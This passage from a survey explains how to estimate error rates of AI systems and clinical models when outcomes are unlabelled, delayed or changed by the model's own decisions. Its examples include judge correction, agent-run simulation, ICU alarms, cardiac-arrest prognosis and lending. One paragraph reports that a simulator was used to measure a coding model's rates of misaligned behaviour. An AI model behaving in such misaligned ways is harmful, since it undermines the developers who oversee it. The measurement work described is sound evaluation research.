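A developer may have human labels for an old model's responses and none for the new model's. Prediction-powered inference corrects an automatic judge's scores by the judge's average error on the labelled responses, so the estimate for the new model is biased if that error differs between the two models. Suppose the judge overestimates the success rate on long answers by 10 percentage points and is accurate on short ones. Long answers make up 20% of the old model's responses and 80% of the new model's. If the judge's scores give the new model a success rate of 70%, the correction subtracts 2 points when it should subtract 8.

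Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, reweight the labelled responses to resemble the new model's, without using output probabilities. They convert each request and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then choose the weights w that minimize the total distance between the labelled responses and the new ones. In its simplest form, this matches each new response with its nearest labelled neighbour. The estimate is

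average judge score on new responses + Σ w × (human label − judge score)

where the sum covers the labelled responses. In the example, most new answers are long, so most are matched with long labelled answers, and the correction comes close to 8 points.

The method replaces overlap between exact texts with overlap between meanings, which is far easier to achieve. It also assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on similar texts. This is doubtful for factual errors, because two answers that differ only by a "not" or a digit may have almost identical embeddings even though only one is right.

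Xiang and colleagues tested it on human preferences between responses from different models. The quantity to estimate was how often people preferred the new model's response to an opponent's. The table shows the average error in percentage points, using a weighted panel of small language models as the judge:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large automatic judge, uncorrected | 15.3 | 22.8 | 15.9 |
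| Prediction-powered inference | 8.6 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Doubly robust, estimated weights | 8.8 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

OTROPE had the lowest error for all three models, but its lead for Claude is uncertain because its error varied widely across the ten repetitions (a standard deviation of 7.7 points). With a much cruder embedding, it was best or tied for best in three of four comparisons. But an average error of 5 or 10 points is acceptable only for a quantity like a win rate, and is too large to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 4%.

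The analysis also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled requests come from the same population. This assumption would fail if an insurer's reviewers labelled only escalated cases, and an easy case might then have no labelled neighbour. Xiang and colleagues leave conversations and agents for future work.

### Simulating tools and environments

Stored inputs are not enough to rerun an agent, because its later inputs depend on its actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay in which a new model receives the tool outputs recorded for an old one. This works until the new model runs a different search or edits a different file, for which the log has no result. Running the new model on the live systems instead is risky because it is untested, and those systems may have changed since the original run.

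Williams and colleagues use another language model to simulate the missing tool outputs. They tried this on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's internal coding agent. The simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A judge model that saw a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. Realistic-looking runs could still contain errors at the wrong rate, but when the researchers reran GPT-5.4 this way, its rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to the real ones.

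The bank Nubank also simulates its customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of a customer-service agent. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in between. The worst version's failure score was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in real conversations. Among simulated customers, 15% wrote at least 200 words, compared with 0.1% of real customers. Nubank uses the simulation to choose candidates for live trials, which doesn't require accurate failure rates. In one such trial, the chosen model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage points.

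Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, learn the simulator from logs instead of building it. They train a neural network, the world model, on an old agent's runs to predict what the environment will return after each action. The new agent takes an action, the world model generates the next observation in compressed form, and the two alternate until the simulated task ends. Another part of the network predicts the reward. The average reward over many simulated runs is the estimate of the new agent's performance.

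They tested six sets of agents on four benchmarks covering question answering, science experiments in a text game, household tasks and online shopping. In five of the sets, they made five versions of one agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared the world model's ranking of the versions with the ranking in the real environment. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 and was at least 0.67 in every set. Weighting was unlikely to work here because the weights of whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

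However, a ranking of five agents is weak evidence. For one set of household agents, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Self-normalized weighting achieved correlations of 0.90 or more in three of the sets, which Liu and colleagues attribute to numbers too small for the computer to represent. If a broken method can score that well, a high score doesn't prove that a method works. The task was also fairly easy. An agent that acts at random more often will usually do worse, so ranking the versions by randomness alone might have matched the world model.

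The test also doesn't measure whether the estimated error rates are accurate, because a world model that doubled every agent's failures would produce the same ranking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured ranking rather than the accuracy of the values, and that prediction errors can accumulate from step to step. They suggest ranking agents with the world model, then running only the most promising or the hardest to tell apart in the real environment.

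## Decisions that change the outcome or the next round of data

Running an agent in a real environment changes that environment, and many ordinary predictions also change the outcomes they are judged against. When a hospital's AI predicts that a patient will deteriorate, a doctor may intervene and prevent it, and the prediction is then recorded as a false alarm. Using the correct observation probabilities doesn't fix this, because the system predicted what would happen without the intervention and the hospital recorded what happened after it. The problem doesn't arise with an insurer's answer on a claim, which is right or wrong regardless of what anyone does next.

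### Alarms that prevent what they predict

Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 patients and raises an alarm for 200. Without the tool, 100 of those 200 would deteriorate, and so would 20 of the other 800. The tool is wrong about 120 patients (100 false alarms and 20 misses), or 12%. If doctors respond to the alarms and prevent 40 of the deteriorations, the records will contain 140 false alarms and 20 misses, an error rate of 16%. The tool appears worse as treatment becomes more effective, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a "victim of its own success". Weighting doesn't correct the error rate here, because every outcome is recorded and so every case has a weight of 1.

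Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct for this by estimating how many bad outcomes the tool prevented:

prevented share = (share treated after − share treated before) × reduction in risk from treatment

This simple form assumes that treatment works equally well before and after the tool's introduction. It also assumes that the tool affects patients only through its alarms, so outcomes among patients without an alarm need no correction. If doctors treated 5% of patients before and 15% after, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 40 percentage points, the tool prevented deterioration in 4% of patients, or 40 people. Counting their alarms as correct instead of false brings the error rate back to 12%.

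In simulations by Ansari and colleagues, the tool raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. As a result, the measured share of bad outcomes that the tool predicted was about 40% too low, and the measured share of alarms that were right was about 65% too low. The corrected figures closely followed the true ones. But a hospital has to estimate the effect of treatment from its own records, where sicker patients are more likely to get treatment, so the correction still requires unconfoundedness. If the hospital estimated that treatment cut risk by 30 points instead of 40, it would estimate the error rate at 13%.

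Hiding the tool's output for a few randomly chosen patients avoids this assumption, and so does withholding laboratory alerts. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on a tool, patients without its warnings may be at risk.

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while harming patients, and that a decline in its ability to rank patients by risk may be a sign of benefit. A hospital that judged its models only by measured performance might therefore keep a harmful one or drop a useful one.

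### Alarms that prompt tests

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) describe a standard record for each use of a medical AI model. They tried it in four places, including an intensive care unit in Bern where a deployed model warns of organ failure. In the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure, staff measured the patient's lactate, a blood marker, 74% of the time, compared with 60% in control periods. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarm may not have caused the extra tests, since staff may have noticed the same deterioration themselves.

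If alarms do prompt lactate tests, they affect which failures staff record, because high lactate is one of the signs that define circulatory failure. Staff are then more likely to detect a failure after an alarm than without one, which makes the model's measured error rate too low. Successful treatment makes the measured rate too high, and both effects can occur in the same ward, so the hospital may not know whether the rate is too low or too high overall.

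The Bern records also revealed a fault that earlier testing had largely missed. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors test the patients they are worried about. The earlier evaluation had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when this fault matters most.

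### Recovery after cardiac arrest

Many people remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted. If doctors see no hope of recovery, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody then learns whether the patient would have woken. If the hospital counted these deaths as poor outcomes, an AI that predicted "no recovery" for these patients would appear to be right every time, so its measured error rate would be too low.

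*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either remained unresponsive at discharge or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 had uncertain outcomes. Life support was withdrawn from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers counted the 564 as uncertain because doctors may have held back some treatments.

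Timing adds to the uncertainty because half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake, but a quarter of the withdrawals came within 37 hours. The share of all patients who had the potential to recover is 26% if every uncertain patient would have died anyway, and 86% if all of them would have recovered. Elmer and colleagues consider this range too wide to be useful.

They therefore asked 38 specialists to judge what would have happened if treatment had continued. Groups of three or four reviewed each case by video, looked at the original brain scans and recordings, and then independently chose one of seven probability ranges. This took 1,032 expert-hours. In 36% of the uncertain cases, all the experts put the chance of recovery below 1%. In 16%, all put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 48% they disagreed on whether it was below 1%. They agreed more often on whether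 the chance was below 10%, and in 86% of cases every expert said it was.

### How far to trust the experts

When the experts saw 34 of the cases again at least a year later, their typical answer was unchanged. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and no expert gave any of them less than a 25% chance of recovery. This second check is limited because the case files ran up to hospital discharge, so they may have contained signs of recovery, and because it included no patients who had done badly despite full treatment.

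In the uncertain cases, the experts knew that the patient had died, which may have influenced them as an AI's answer influences a reviewer. They had also trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides how the patient would otherwise have fared. If doctors in general are too pessimistic about some kind of patient, a panel of doctors will probably be too pessimistic as well. Treating their consensus as the truth has the same weakness as using expert decisions to fill in missing labels.

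The choice of labels greatly affects a model trained on them. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compared ten ways of handling the hidden outcomes, some based on past decisions and others on the experts. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, so accuracy on those patients gives no reason to prefer one model over another. But for 19.6% of test patients with hidden outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%.

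Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, found a similar problem in 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had hidden outcomes. They trained neural networks that gave varying weight to the experts' estimates and to known poor outcomes:

| Weight on experts and poor outcomes | AUROC, known outcomes | Mean square error, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, hidden outcomes |
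|---|---|---|---|
| None extra | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

A hospital that looked only at the AUROC, which measures ranking, would consider the three models equivalent, even though the first predicts a far better chance for many of the hidden patients than the experts do.

Agreement with the experts also came with high error on known outcomes. Since 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, predicting a 68% chance of recovery for each of them would give a mean square error of 0.218. The second and third models did worse than this baseline. One possible reason is that doctors withdrew treatment partly because of signs that the models' short list of features left out. Another is that the experts were too pessimistic. Shen and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, and they say that agreement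 with the experts should not be taken to mean that a model has recovered the true probabilities.

### Patients whose treatment continued

Better evidence comes from places where doctors seldom withdraw treatment early. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients from eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A year later, 67% had died or were severely disabled. The researchers tested standard warning signs such as missing reflexes and abnormal brain activity. Sixteen patients had two or more of these signs at their last examination within 14 days, and none of them had a good outcome.

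With so few patients, up to 17% of people with these signs could still recover, by the same calculation as for a clean audit. Goetze and colleagues point out that larger studies in South Korea and Italy also found no false predictions of a poor outcome from pairs of such signs. Doctors in the Italian study did not withdraw treatment. But Elmer and colleagues warn that even where withdrawal is prohibited, doctors may give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

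The German study excluded patients whose treatment ended early, and these patients had worse signs on average. A standard test found no brain response to nerve stimulation in 48% of them, compared with only three of the patients who stayed in the study. The study's model gave 27 of 30 excluded patients at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome. These predictions are plausible, but they are extrapolations, because the excluded patients overlap little with those who stayed in the study.

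### What a heart tracing can't show

Schubert and colleagues found that models reading heart tracings (ECGs), when trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test, can rank untested patients worse than chance. In their simulation, weighting the tested patients by their probability of being tested given the ECG did not prevent this. Only weights based on the true probabilities, which also depended on clinical signs hidden from the model, restored a useful ranking.

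The reversal occurred only with both selective testing and disease that the ECG doesn't show. When such disease made up 70% of cases, the AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5 once testing was about 60% of the way from random to fully targeted, and reached 0.38 when testing was fully targeted. With fully targeted testing, the reversal began when such disease made up 35–40% of cases.

This suggests choosing a different target for the model to predict. Schubert and colleagues trained models on Chinese patients who had all had angiography, each to predict a different diagnosis, and applied them to an emergency department's records:

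| Diagnosis the model was trained to predict | AUROC, catheterized patients | AUROC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

The outcome for catheterized patients was a procedure to restore blood flow, while for untested patients it was a major cardiac event within 30 days, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The models' ranking within each column is more informative. A hospital that chose a model by its results in catheterized patients would pick the first one, which is almost useless for untested patients.

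Unstable angina often leaves the ECG normal, so the third model probably learned to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. But among untested patients, a normal ECG mostly suggests good health. Their rate of cardiac events was 5.7% in the tenth with the highest angina scores, compared with 34.3% in the tenth with the lowest. Schubert and colleagues recommend predicting disease that the ECG can reveal, or also giving the model the symptoms and blood results.

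### Retraining on the cases a model selected

A lender's model can influence who applies, how they present themselves and whether their finances improve. Performative prediction is the theory of models that change the population they make predictions about. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* adds the condition that the lender sees repayment outcomes only for people whose model scores reached a threshold.

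Let J(φ, θ) be the average loss, or penalty for wrong predictions, of model θ on the cases that arise while model φ is in use. After each round, the lender retrains by choosing the θ with the lowest J(φ, θ), which becomes the new φ. A model is stable if retraining on the population it produces returns the same model. In 2020, Perdomo and others proved that retraining on complete data converges to a stable model if the population responds mildly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is well behaved.

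The proof fails when the lender trains only on accepted applicants. The paper's main negative result is that one round of such retraining can produce a model as far from the one trained on complete data as the permitted range allows. In its example, all applicants would repay, and x is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the rest. The model's score is θx, where θ can be anything from 0 to some maximum, and the lender grants a loan if the score is at least 0. Retraining on complete data sets θ to 0, so everyone gets a loan.

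But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it refuses everyone with x = −1. It then sees outcomes only for applicants with x = 1, who always repay, so retraining raises θ to the maximum and keeps it there. The model is then wrong about 90% of applicants, but the records contain no errors. Nobody changes their behaviour in this example, so selection alone causes the failure.

The proposed repair, robust retraining, uses real outcomes for accepted applicants and a worst-case loss for refused ones. The worst case depends on limits on a refused applicant's chance of repaying, which are based on similar accepted applicants. If that chance can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference between applicants, and an accepted applicant two units away has a 70% chance of repaying, the refused applicant's chance is at least 40%. The paper proves that robust retraining stays within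 a bounded distance of the stable model, but not that it converges.

In a lending simulation with 400 rounds, the average gap between the limits narrowed to about 0.08. Robust retraining came closer to the stable model than any other method that lacked complete data. A doubly robust estimator diverged, probably because refused applicants had no chance of a loan. The main simulation assumed that the lender knew the figure of 0.15, which it can't learn from accepted applicants alone. In a further test, the researchers estimated the figure from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

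A lender that replaces its model has two error rates to consider, the new model's error rate on today's applicants and its error rate on the applicants it will attract. Accepting applicants at random while the old model is in use gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate on today's applicants. The error rate on future applicants will probably be higher if people learn to imitate whatever the new model rewards, and the lender can measure it only by continuing random acceptance after the change.

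### Outcomes that arrive late

An organisation that treats "nothing reported yet" as "nothing went wrong" can make its system look better or worse than it is. In Manapat's invented example of a million payments, a fraud model misses 10,000 frauds and wrongly blocks about 20,000 legitimate payments, an error rate of 3.0%. Suppose the company calculates the rate when cardholders have disputed only half of the frauds. It counts 5,000 missed frauds instead of 10,000. But among the 5,000 blocked payments it released at random, it sees 2,000 frauds instead of 4,000. It therefore estimates that the model wrongly blocked 60,000 payments, which puts the error rate at 6.5%.

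The estimated share of frauds caught is still 89%, because the delay halves both the numerator and the denominator. An organisation monitoring that share could therefore miss the problem.

The simplest fix is to evaluate only payments old enough for nearly all disputes to have arrived. A company that can't wait can divide the number of frauds reported so far by the share usually reported by that age, here one half. This works only if disputes still arrive at the usual speed, and if that speed is the same for allowed and released payments. Noori and colleagues designed a record that helps with either approach, because it gives each prediction an identifier and lets a hospital add the outcome later.

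In medicine, the date of measurement can change the recorded outcome. Elmer and colleagues counted patients who were unresponsive at discharge as poor outcomes, though some may have woken later. A model that correctly predicted such a recovery would count as wrong.

### Cases that compete for attention

Standard methods assume that the decision on one case doesn't affect another, a condition called no interference. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a hospital where all sepsis alerts go to one physician assistant, who can monitor only a limited number of patients per shift. Each alert may delay help for another patient, and the problem grows with the number of alerts. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite an evaluation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which raised alerts for 18% of hospital patients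 but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

Suppose a hospital tests such a tool by turning on alerts for a random half of patients. The assistant's time goes to that half, and the other half may get less attention than before the tool existed. If so, the trial will overstate the benefit of giving alerts for everyone. Randomizing whole shifts instead of patients avoids most of this bias, because all patients competing for the assistant's time are then in the same group.

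A case's chance of being reviewed can also depend on how many other cases compete for review. Suppose an insurer's reviewers can check 100 claims a day. On a quiet day, the AI decides 500 claims and gets 10% wrong. On the day after a storm, it decides 2,000 and gets 20% wrong. The reviewers pick 100 claims at random each day and find 10 errors on the quiet day and 20 after the storm. If the insurer uses the average review probability of 8%, each error counts 12.5 times and the estimated error rate is 15%. Using each day's own probability (20% and 5%) gives the true rate of 18%. The average gives too low an estimate because reviewers check a smaller share of claims on the day with the higher error rate.

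### Rules that depend on earlier results

Organisations usually change their rules because of what their records show. In Bern, 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when staff are already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped notifying doctors of alarms in that hour. These alarms could prompt treatment before the change but not after it, so anyone using the records should analyse the two periods separately.

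Pooling can cause bias even when nothing about the cases changes. Suppose the true error rate for one kind of claim is 2%. An insurer audits 50 of these claims in January, and audits another 50 in February only if it found an error in the first batch. It has a 36% chance of finding none, which leaves its estimate at zero with no further audit to correct it. If the January estimate is too high by chance, the February audit usually pulls it back down. Averaged over many repetitions, the share of errors among all audited claims is about 1.6%, below the true rate of 2%.

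The insurer can avoid this by cutting the February audit to, say, 10 files instead of stopping. It should then calculate each month's error rate separately and weight the months by their number of claims. February's rate is unbiased whatever the January result, because that result affects only how many files reviewers open, not which ones. Pooling all the audited files would still give too low a figure, about 1.8%.

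More records from older versions of a model don't necessarily help. In the lending simulation, a method that reused data from earlier deployments did almost exactly as well as training on accepted applicants alone. Records from several versions can widen overlap only if the versions accepted different kinds of people.

Cases also change for reasons unrelated to the model, which is called drift. Noori and colleagues examined 2.9 million predictions of whether patients at a New York health system would miss their appointments. The model's AUROC was 0.646 overall but fell by up to 0.084 during severe weather, when more patients stayed away. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of all predictions, so this error barely affected the overall figures. An estimate from calm weather or daytime appointments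 would have been too optimistic about severe weather or evening appointments.

Auditing throughout the year and reporting results by period makes drift easier to see, but it leaves few cases in each period. In Bern, the gap in AUROC between men and women reached 0.311 in one 18-day period and briefly triggered a statistical warning. Noori and colleagues think small numbers of patients were the likely cause. An insurer that audits 2,000 accepted claims a year checks about 170 a month. At an error rate of 1%, it would expect fewer than two errors a month, so even a doubling of the rate could easily be mistaken for chance variation.
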